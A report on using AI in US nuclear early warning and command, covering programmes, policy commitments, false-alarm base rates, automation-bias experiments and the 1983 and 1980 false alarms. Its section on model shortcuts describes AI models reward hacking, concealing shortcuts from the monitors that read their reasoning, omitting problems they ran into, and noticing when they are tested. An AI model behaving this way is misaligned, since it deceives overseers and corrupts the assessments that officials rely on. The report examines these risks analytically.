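Perrow's list of features is still useful for judging a proposed change. Limited understanding and indirect information both make a system more complex, so adding a model that nobody can fully explain would push warning further towards the dangerous corner of his chart. Horowitz and colleagues also expect that poorly applied automation could make early warning more opaque to its users. But they think good automation could give leaders more time in a crisis, which would loosen the coupling. An AI tool could both add complexity and loosen coupling, and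 Perrow's theory offers no way to calculate which effect would be larger.

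## Official and expert accounts of AI in nuclear warning and command

Whether an AI tool makes nuclear warning safer depends on what it does and where it is used in the chain from the sensors to the President. Much of this information is secret. Contracts and calls for bids describe some systems in detail, but commanders who praise AI in speeches rarely name specific systems.

### In use, under contract and proposed

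Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes today's US warning systems as semi-automated. Software helps detect and track possible launches, and operators decide whether they are threats. Such software does not necessarily use machine learning.

The best public evidence of newer AI inside nuclear command concerns cybersecurity. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) mention cybersecurity as an area of continuing work, which leaves open how much of this AI is in service. They also write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

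The most relevant development project is a machine-learning filter that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Its task is narrow, and engineers can test it on recordings of real test launches. In November 2026, Agahi still treated the filter's success as an open question.

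Much more money is going into missile defence. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, signed 20 agreements with 12 companies in late 2025 and early 2026 for space-based interceptors. The interceptors are meant to join Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, in a demonstration by 2028. The command states that tracking and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence". Senior officers also expect AI to have a key role in the shield's command system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

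Shooting down a missile and deciding whether to retaliate are different tasks, but they share information. Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads US Strategic Command, which runs nuclear operations, wrote before his confirmation that his command and Space Command were working together on Golden Dome's requirements, including those for threat warning and attack assessment (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the Pentagon's strategy for linking all its forces relies on AI to "make sense" of incoming data and lists the integration of nuclear command among its five lines of effort. AI bought for missile defence could therefore influence nuclear warnings without anyone formally deciding to use it for that purpose.

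Other proposed uses of AI are less closely tied to the warning centre. The Air Force wants a single AI interface for its Minuteman missile maintenance data, which is spread across about 60 disconnected systems (TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*). There seems to be no public account of a machine-learning model running a US naval reactor or helping a missile submarine's crew authenticate an order.

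The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* raises a different concern, that AI is entering systems meant to predict a launch before it happens. Operations at this stage, which officials call "left of launch", include cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. A false prediction would be harder to catch than a false launch alarm, because no missile would be expected in flight yet and radar could not disprove it. The magazine infers the trend from government documents, contract records and commanders' statements, so its evidence is weaker than a published contract for a named system.

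### The plan to fuse warning data

The most detailed public plan is a call for bids from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Bids for the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* closed on September 24, 2026, so this is a proposal, not a working system. The project description does not mention nuclear command, but it covers missile threats and the types of sensor that nuclear warning depends on.

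The software would take in satellite images, radar data, live video and secret intelligence reports, and identify which concern the same object. It would then attribute the event to a particular weapon or country and issue an alert with a confidence score. The DIU wants results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. This requirement doesn't limit how long an analyst may think. But the alerts would also go directly to other machines, to drive what the DIU calls "automated command-and-control (C2) workflows".

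Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, explains that the Pentagon wants AI because operators face fast objects, short deadlines and unclear data, and have to ration expensive interceptors. In missile defence, occasionally wasting an interceptor may be acceptable if it makes the response faster. A false alarm in nuclear warning could do far more harm, so a setting that suits missile defence may not suit the officers who brief the President.

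Some of the DIU's requirements would be familiar to a SUBSAFE auditor. Bidders must document their models and training data, and outputs must show where each piece of data came from. Other requirements would trouble the same auditor:

- The software should find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", so an analyst could not easily check an alert by repeating the work.
- The DIU counts automated retraining in service as an advantage. Under SUBSAFE, a part that someone has disturbed loses its certification until the yard has checked it again.
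- Outputs must have "transparent reasoning", but the description does not define it, so a fluent but unreliable explanation might be enough.
- The tool should support three arrangements: an analyst who takes part in each decision, a person who supervises and can step in, and full automation. The call doesn't say which alerts belong to which.

### What Strategic Command has said

General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said in October 2024 that AI and data analysis would give commanders "decision advantage". He also wanted "a human decision in the loop", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) reported.

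Correll, a submariner who has worked with missile submarines, has continued the emphasis on technology. At the command's 2026 symposium, he listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, along with modernizing nuclear command (Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*). He has also called for protecting the integrity of the information used in operational decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

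These remarks show that the command wants AI, but not which steps between sensor and submarine AI would change. They are also compatible with Scharre and Depp's view that nuclear uses have low priority, since a commander can list a task that receives little money or attention.

### What the rules cover

US officials and Congress have made several commitments to human control. They differ in how much they say about advice that reaches the President before a decision:

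| Commitment | What it requires | What it leaves open about advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the President's decision | How much of a model's assessment that human must be able to check |
| Defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the need for positive human action to carry them out | Assessments that reach the President before any order exists |
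| US-China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Everything that happens before the decision, including warning |

The 2022 posture review makes the broadest commitment, because the word "informing" covers warning and analysis. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. But a later administration can replace a posture review. The 2025 act is law, but section 1638 states a policy and sets no test that a system has to pass.

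Scharre and Depp, who had argued for an agreement like the one with China, call it a valuable first step but say much work remains. Commitments since then have added little. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution urging human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, and the United States voted against it. Correll told senators that the President should remain the only person who can authorize nuclear use, but that does not cover what the President reads before deciding.

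In Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams objects to relying on a "human in the loop". She doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they need AI to keep up. Suppose a model estimates a 97 percent chance that a missile attack is under way. An analyst cannot tell why the model gave that figure but has no evidence against it, and passes it on. The President reads it and orders a launch, which officers carry out by hand. Humans took part at every stage, but none of them could check the model's assessment. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

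AI has already raised concerns in conventional targeting, where critics warned at a Washington hearing in September 2026 that it may pick targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). On February 28, 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Agahi. The US military was using AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets, and press reports cited by Newsweek in November blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. But the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, Palantir said there was no evidence that its targeting software was at fault, and the public still does not know whether a model proposed the school as a target.

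### The case for better warning and more time

Agahi, who also warns of over-reliance on AI, describes three ways it could prevent a false alarm. It could combine data that analysts would struggle to process in a crisis. It could compare the heat of a suspected launch with known missile signatures. It could also spot readings that suggest a broken sensor, which matters because technical faults have caused several past false alarms.

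Sensor checks are probably the most promising of these, because sensors produce large amounts of ordinary data and engineers can find out afterwards whether a suspect sensor was broken. Judging whether a launch is hostile is much harder, and Agahi points out that it requires political and military context that a model may lack.

Some supporters want AI to help with that kind of judgment too. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that it could help people "understand escalation pathways", the ways a crisis might grow into a nuclear war, but that a computer must never make the decision. A model built for this would have almost nothing to learn from, because no crisis between nuclear powers has ended in a nuclear exchange.

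The other hoped-for benefit is more time to decide. If the President has ten minutes and software cuts the analysts' work from four minutes to one, the President could have thirteen. The extra minutes would help only if everyone spends them on checking. A commander who sees an advantage in speed may want to act sooner instead.

The land-based missiles are the main source of the time pressure, but Correll told the senators that he opposed lowering their alert level. He considers them the most responsive part of the force and believes their readiness deters attack. If he is right, faster analysis is one of the few ways left to give a president more time. Otherwise, lowering the alert level would gain more time than software could.

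### How often an alarm would be right

A very accurate model can still give mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a real attack causes one in a million of the events a model assesses. If the model detects 99.9 percent of attacks and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless events, it will give about 100 false alarms for every attack it detects.

In ten million events there would be ten attacks, and the model would almost certainly flag all of them. It would also flag about 1,000 of the harmless events. About 10 of its 1,010 alarms, or 1 percent, would be right.

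In general, if *b* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks the model detects and *f* the share of harmless events it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is right is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The numbers are illustrative, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most:

| Assumption | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| Original figures | About 1% |
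| The model detects every attack | About 1% |
| It wrongly flags one harmless event in a million | About 50% |
| One event in 1,000 is an attack, as might be true in a severe crisis | About 91% |

The third row is the best argument for software like Northrop Grumman's. Removing 99 percent of the false alarms would raise the credibility of an alarm far more than detecting the last few attacks would. But the software's makers would have to show that it did not reduce false alarms by missing more attacks.

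The last row shows that the same alarm from the same model could be almost worthless on a quiet day and very convincing during a war. Analysts have to estimate the base rate themselves by judging another government's intentions. A crisis can also raise the false alarm rate by producing more harmless events that look hostile, such as exercises and missiles leaving their garrisons.

A rate of one real attack per million events is probably too high for peacetime. If the system assessed 1,000 events a day, that rate would mean a nuclear attack about every three years. With a more realistic rate, far fewer than 1 percent of alarms would correspond to real attacks.

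An alarm with a 1 percent chance of being right justifies looking for other evidence but does not justify a launch. If a second sensor, a radar with the same error rates, also indicated an attack, and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, the chance of a real attack would rise from 1 percent to 99 percent.

That jump depends on the two sensors' errors being independent. If only one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms also set off the second, an alarm from both would be right about half the time. Using both satellites and radars makes a shared error unlikely. But if a single model interprets the data from both, as it might in a system like the DIU's, one flaw in the model could affect both readings, and analysts could mistake the resulting agreement for independent confirmation.

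Confidence scores could mislead them further. The DIU considers the ability to use synthetic data an advantage, and a model for detecting nuclear attacks would have to rely on such data. If engineers trained the model on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, it could learn to treat the two as equally likely. An alarm from a model with these error rates would then carry a score of about 99.99 percent when the true chance of an attack was 1 percent. Engineers can correct the score if they know the real base rate, but nobody knows the base rate of nuclear attacks.

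### Leveson's case for keeping AI out

These calculations also assume that the model has stable, measured error rates. But Nancy Leveson argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) that software does not fail at random as a worn part does, so engineers cannot give it a meaningful probability of failure. She concludes that AI is "unassurable" and has no place in nuclear command.

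She starts by explaining why nuclear weapons have not exploded by accident. Designers relied on simple mechanical devices and three principles. They shielded the parts that set off the bomb from stray electricity (isolation), used an arming signal unlike anything an accident would produce (incompatibility), and chose essential parts that would stop working in a fire before the shielding failed (inoperability). Engineers kept software out of these measures and could analyse each one thoroughly.

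Software can cause accidents even when nothing breaks. Leveson describes one in which a Navy pilot and the aircraft's software both did what they were supposed to do. The pilot followed instructions to aim at the aircraft ahead and fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile if something blocked the chosen one. An antenna was in the way of the dummy, so the software fired a live missile.

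Leveson thinks engineers can make complex systems safer with better methods. She praises the space shuttle's flight code and does not want to ban all software. In 2005 the Missile Defense Agency used her hazard analysis to look for ways its system might launch an interceptor by mistake. Engineers asked when each command would be dangerous and what could cause the system to send it then. In one scenario, the system orders a launch station to get ready, then identifies the target as friendly and cancels the order. The two messages travel by different channels, so the cancellation could arrive first and leave the station ready to fire.

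To find such problems, the analysts read specifications and asked developers what the software would treat as an active target. Developers of a machine-learned model could not answer that question completely. Engineers could still use hazard analysis to find where a wrong assessment would be dangerous and add a barrier there, but the analysis would not show when the model would be wrong.

AI has become far more capable over seven years, but this objection remains. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, compare AI with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons. They write that nothing comparable can reveal whether an AI system will cause harm, and that methods for examining a model's internal workings do not yet give conclusive evidence.

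Leveson's case is weaker on two points. She credits conservative engineering for most of the safe record in nuclear command, although luck and careful people may also have contributed. She also holds AI to a standard of exhaustive testing that human analysts don't meet either. An advisory tool should be compared with the warning system as it works today. If a filter reliably removed false tracks and analysts could still see the raw data, rejecting the filter might leave the country with more false alarms.

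Her objection is much stronger for a tool that merges all the evidence into one score, because analysts then have less to compare the score with. It is strongest for anything that can act by itself. She accepts that keeping software out of critical functions will no longer be possible, so she advises using as little complexity as the job permits.

### Fail-safe reviews

Scharre and Depp take a position between Leveson's ban and the advocates' hopes. They argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks, and they favor agreements on human control to limit the risks. If nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon, officials still have time to set conditions before they depend on the tools.

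The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants every nuclear-armed country to hold fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These independent, periodic reviews examine how a country's nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authorization. Williams writes that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central and that engineers can test the systems adequately. AI may undermine all three assumptions.

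She also says that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand the models. Naval Reactors avoids this problem by employing its own expert engineers, but the Pentagon would find it harder to do the same for AI because commercial companies lead its development.

A review has advantages over a general promise of human control. Reviewers can trace a warning from sensor to President, note every point where a model has changed it, and ask what the analyst at that point could do if the model was wrong. They can also examine the intelligence and missile-defence systems that feed nuclear command.

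However, reviewers can only recommend changes, and the Pentagon was slow to complete those recommended by the 2014 reviews. Periodic review also suits equipment that changes slowly. If operators retrained a model every month, reviewers who came every five years would examine about one version in sixty, and that version would be replaced within a month.

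## Experiments on people who take machine advice, and tests of AI models

Anyone who relies on a human in the loop assumes that the human will notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1990s, first on students in simple flight simulators and more recently on cadets and serving soldiers. They distinguish two forms of automation bias. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, and a commission error when they follow the machine's wrong advice despite better evidence. In a nuclear warning centre, an omission error could mean missing an attack, and a commission error could mean passing on a false alarm. Analysts could also reject good advice because it came from a machine, the opposite mistake, which is called algorithm aversion.

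### Students with a computer aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had the computer aid, and the researchers told them that it could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

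The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. A designer who looked only at these totals would keep the aid and might not notice that people had become much worse at catching the events it missed. In nuclear warning, those few events could matter more than all the others.

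The students guessed that the aid was about 82 percent reliable when it was actually 94 percent reliable, so blind faith in the computer does not explain the result. Those who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges. This correlation, among 39 people, suggests a cause but does not prove one.

### Training, a second person and accountability

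Skitka's group then tried several remedies on 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the computer. The crews also received different training:

| What the researchers told the crew | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the computer against the gauges | 3.84 |
| You must check it | 3.31 |
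| You must check it, and people tend to rely on such aids too much, in these two ways | 2.59 |

Explaining the bias to participants cut commission errors by about a third. Ordering them to check, showing them the "Verify" prompt and adding a second crew member each made no detectable difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

The result for pairs is discouraging for the use of two-person rules to catch a machine's mistakes, but the second student also had multiplication problems to do, as a stand-in for a copilot's other duties. With only 48 crews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of half an error. The training result fits Rickover's view that operators need to know why they follow a rule, although these students had a short briefing and Skitka tested them immediately afterwards.

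Skitka also tested whether people disbelieved the gauges or failed to look at them. In written scenarios, students saw the computer's advice and the gauge readings side by side, along with how reliable each was. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant. For half of them, the computer reported an overheating core while the gauges looked normal, and for the other half it was the reverse. The students showed no general preference for the computer. This suggests that commission errors come mainly from not looking at the gauges. Designers can make that less likely by showing the raw readings as prominently as the advice.

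The students tended to follow whichever source called for a shutdown, especially when a missed fault could have released radioactivity. That habit suits a reactor, but in a warning centre it would lead analysts to treat a doubtful alarm as real.

Another common proposal is to make people answer for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested this on pilots of aircraft with computerized displays. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and those pilots may have been more careful in general.

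The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected signs that had not appeared. Navy critiques depend on the people involved to establish what happened. After a false alarm, investigators would need a recording of the analyst's screen.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries and at West Point

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

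People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 percent of the time. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident. However, they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these percentages do not measure automation bias alone. Participants who got none of the practice rounds right changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right, which is reasonable because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

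Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and separated good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The main analysis is limited to the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves, and to cases in which the AI contradicted their first answer.

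| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all contradictions | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed the AI when its advice was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all contradictions | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. The last row understates this, because its total includes the cases in which the AI was wrong and rejecting its advice was right.

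The cadets were less likely than the public to follow bad advice, but no more likely to accept good advice. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training helped protect them from bad advice but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task and knew more about AI, and the statistical adjustment cannot fully account for these differences. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had become much more familiar.

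The cadets also responded to evidence of testing, changing their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the source had been tested extensively and 4.6 percent when it had not. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. An accurate test certificate would help users like the cadets, but a misleading one would probably harm them more than it would harm people who ignore certificates.

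Everyone in these experiments had to give an answer before seeing the advice. A warning centre could adopt the same rule, but the experiments cannot show how much it helps, because they had no comparison group that saw the advice first. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied how people revise a judgment after advice from an opaque algorithm. People tended to stay close to their first view, depending on how confident they were and whether the algorithm agreed with them, and did not seem to treat the advice as evidence of a known strength. Analysts who have to answer first may therefore be more resistant to good advice as well as bad.

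### Soldiers who distrusted or ignored the machine

Experiments on military personnel have often found that they rely too little on AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel that used a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets (abstract reposted in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would harm many civilians, and it disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information.

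Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, and notes that writers on military law often assume it without testing for it. People trusted the AI less than they trusted human officers, but we can't tell from this how often they would catch a wrong recommendation from either. It is also unclear whether the extra detail improved their decisions or only made them more willing to approve. People who know researchers are recording their choices may take more care than an officer reviewing the fiftieth target of the day.

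In Australia, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They showed the cadets film clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if the stranger was clearly hostile. Some clips had labels that imitated AI software and named the objects in view. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. The researchers think the cadets trusted their own eyes. With 81 people, the study could have missed a small effect. Unlike the cadets, warning analysts cannot see the event for themselves, and they depend on sensors and software for everything they know about a missile launch.

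Research on more senior officers has mostly measured their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are experienced officers preparing for higher posts. They said they would trust AI more in strategic decisions if it was precise, under some human control and subject to oversight, particularly international oversight. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which seems to describe the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses and warns that the sample did not represent the US military. The answers show what would make officers accept a system, but not whether they would notice its mistakes. An officer who feels reassured by human control could become less watchful.

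### Explanations and agreement between machines

Experiments on civilians suggest that explanations often make machine advice more persuasive without helping people judge it. An explanation may therefore not help analysts judge a model's answer when they cannot tell why the model gave it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of displaying advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. With a richer display, people followed correct advice 77.4 percent of the time, up from 67.8 percent. They overrode wrong advice 35.4 percent of the time, down from 43.8 percent, though that drop was not statistically significant. People followed the AI more but did not get better at telling when it was right.

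Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the advice is right. With these figures, people would act correctly about 67 percent of the time with the richer display and 62 percent without it. If only 1 percent of the AI's alarms were right, as in the earlier example of a very accurate warning model, and people behaved the same way, they would act correctly about 36 percent of the time with the richer display and 44 percent without it. In practice they would probably learn to distrust such a model, but a display that gains users' trust in tests could still be the wrong choice for a warning centre.

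Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with paid online participants on decisions about teaching. People who saw wrong AI suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none. Tutors were misled less often overall, but when the AI gave only a written explanation of its reasoning, they did not do significantly better than the online participants.

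Experience with AI seems to make people slightly harder to persuade in general. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had used AI before gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion 32.3 percent of the time, against 40.2 percent for people who had not. When their own answer was wrong, they accepted a correct suggestion 47.1 percent of the time, against 51.0 percent for people without experience. Written explanations influenced people without experience most, whether or not the AI was right.

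Several AIs agreeing can mislead people more than one AI's explanation does. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7 percent of the time, and missed 3.9 percent of their chances to benefit from the help. But when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct answer more than 10 percent of the time. When one AI confirmed a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5 percent of the time. Teams that were good at answering questions were not necessarily good at using AI, so a warning centre could not assume that its best analysts would be its best judges of a model.

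### Long watches with few errors

Analysts in a warning centre may make these errors more often than people did in the experiments. The AI in the experiments was wrong often enough for people to notice, about a quarter of the time in one study and about half the time in the aircraft tests. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people make more automation errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A warning filter might go for months without a mistake that anyone notices, and the analysts could lose the habit of checking it.

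The experiments were also short. West Point cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish theirs, while analysts stand watch for hours. The aircraft tests could not measure omission errors, in which a person fails to notice an aircraft that the computer has ignored, because the researchers always asked participants to identify an aircraft.

Analysts, however, know their sensors far better than a student knows a simulator, and they work in teams with written procedures. Those differences could make them more reliable than the students, or less reliable if the procedures encourage staff to trust the machine.

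### Patriot, Aegis and a Soviet false alarm

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases human operators had the final authority to fire, but they accepted wrong identifications from their automated radar systems. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found automation bias throughout the Patriot force, which had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

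Automation bias was only one of several causes of the shootdowns. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, including faults in the equipment that should have distinguished friendly aircraft from missiles. Still, the shootdowns are better evidence about real operations than any of the experiments, because trained crews made these mistakes in combat. They also show that a rule giving humans authority offers little protection if those humans have learned not to question the machine. The Army has since trained Patriot operators on similar scenarios.

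The crew of the Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, made the opposite mistake. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the ship's automated system, Aegis, had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. A questioning attitude therefore has to include doubt about one's own judgment as well as the machine's. One case from each service is not enough to show that the Army trusts machines more than the Navy does. Kahn and colleagues examine air defence incidents in both services and argue that training, design and procedures can all reduce automation bias.

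The field case most relevant to nuclear warning centres comes from the Soviet Union. In September 1983, a satellite warning system reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five missiles. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed the word "launch". The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought the chance of a real attack was about even. He correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

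Horowitz and colleagues describe Petrov's decision as a case of an officer resisting automation bias. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he had his own reason to doubt the computer. But he estimated that he was as likely to be wrong as right. One good decision at even odds is weak evidence of how another officer would have reacted, or of what Petrov would have done if the computer had reported 500 missiles.

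### Whether AI models report their own shortcuts

Naval Reactors depends on crews to report small faults, including their own. A warning centre that used AI to prepare assessments would need the model to do the same, for example by reporting that a data source was missing or that it had skipped a check. Developers cannot assume that a model will report such faults.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people or other software check it for signs of trouble. During training, models often find shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly. If developers penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while continuing to take them. Anyone who counted only the mentions would then wrongly conclude that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

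Navy critiques avoid blame for much the same reason. But a captain can promise not to punish a sailor, who can decide whether to believe it, while developers have no such promise to offer a model. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that AI tools can learn in ways their designers did not intend.

A model can also run into an obstacle, such as a missing file, and give its answer without mentioning the problem. Testers can catch this if they removed the file themselves, but in a real crisis there may be no list of what the model should have received.

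AI models are also hard to certify because they sometimes detect that they are being tested. Signs of this do not prove that a model behaves better in tests than in use, but they make good test results harder to interpret. Inspectors had the same problem with the crew of USS Connecticut, which did its best work for inspections, but they do not have it with steel castings, which are as strong in service as on the test bench.

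These problems mainly concern general-purpose models that write text and carry out long tasks. They matter less for a narrow filter such as Northrop Grumman's than for a language model that summarizes intelligence for the officers who brief the President. If a satellite feed failed and the summary did not mention the failure, those officers might have no other way to find out in time.

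## Which of the practices could survive opaque AI

In June 1980, American command posts received false warnings of a Soviet missile attack, and the officers on duty rejected them. The officers' reasons are on record, so the case can help assess how useful the Navy's practices would be in a warning centre with an opaque model between the staff and the sensors.

### How officers rejected a false attack

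Four command posts shared the job of judging missile warnings. NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, received data from every sensor. It sent its analysis to Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, to the Pentagon's command centre, and to a reserve centre in Maryland. These three posts also received data directly from the satellites and radars that would detect submarine-launched missiles. Their officers could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with the direct data on their displays, as Senators Hart and Goldwater explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

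At about 2:25 a.m. on June 3, Strategic Air Command's display of NORAD's analysis showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it soon reached 200. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes of the first alarm they ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. About 100 B-52 crews did so, according to Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987).

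The displays then made less and less sense. Strategic Air Command's screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already hit their targets. A command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than the 30 or so a land-based Soviet missile would have taken to arrive.

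The officers had reason to doubt the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the numbers differed between posts. The lack of sensor detections was probably the best clue. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's results, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start.

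The cause was a 46-cent chip in a computer that prepared messages for testing NORAD's lines. NORAD sent these messages in a constant stream, in the same format as an attack warning but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, some of the zeros became twos. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so the staff there could not see what the other posts were reading. Borning points out that the messages had none of the standard checks for transmission errors.

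Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war and that the human part of the system had worked. But GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators relied partly on interviews with Air Force staff, who said that every post had recognized the error within minutes. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) asks why, in that case, the Pentagon's duty officer then called a conference of more senior officers. The senators said the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. It seems at least as likely that the procedure continued regardless of what people believed. The bomber crews started their engines again on June 6, while NORAD was running the same equipment to reproduce the fault.

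### The same fault with a model in between

If the four posts had relied on a machine-learned model that combined satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment, a fault like the one in the chip could have put false launch reports into the model's inputs. The model could have treated the conflicting numbers as partial reports of a single attack and shown every post the same assessment of about 200 submarine-launched missiles, with 98 percent confidence. A better model might have flagged the numbers as garbled, but the officers would have needed some protection in case it did not.

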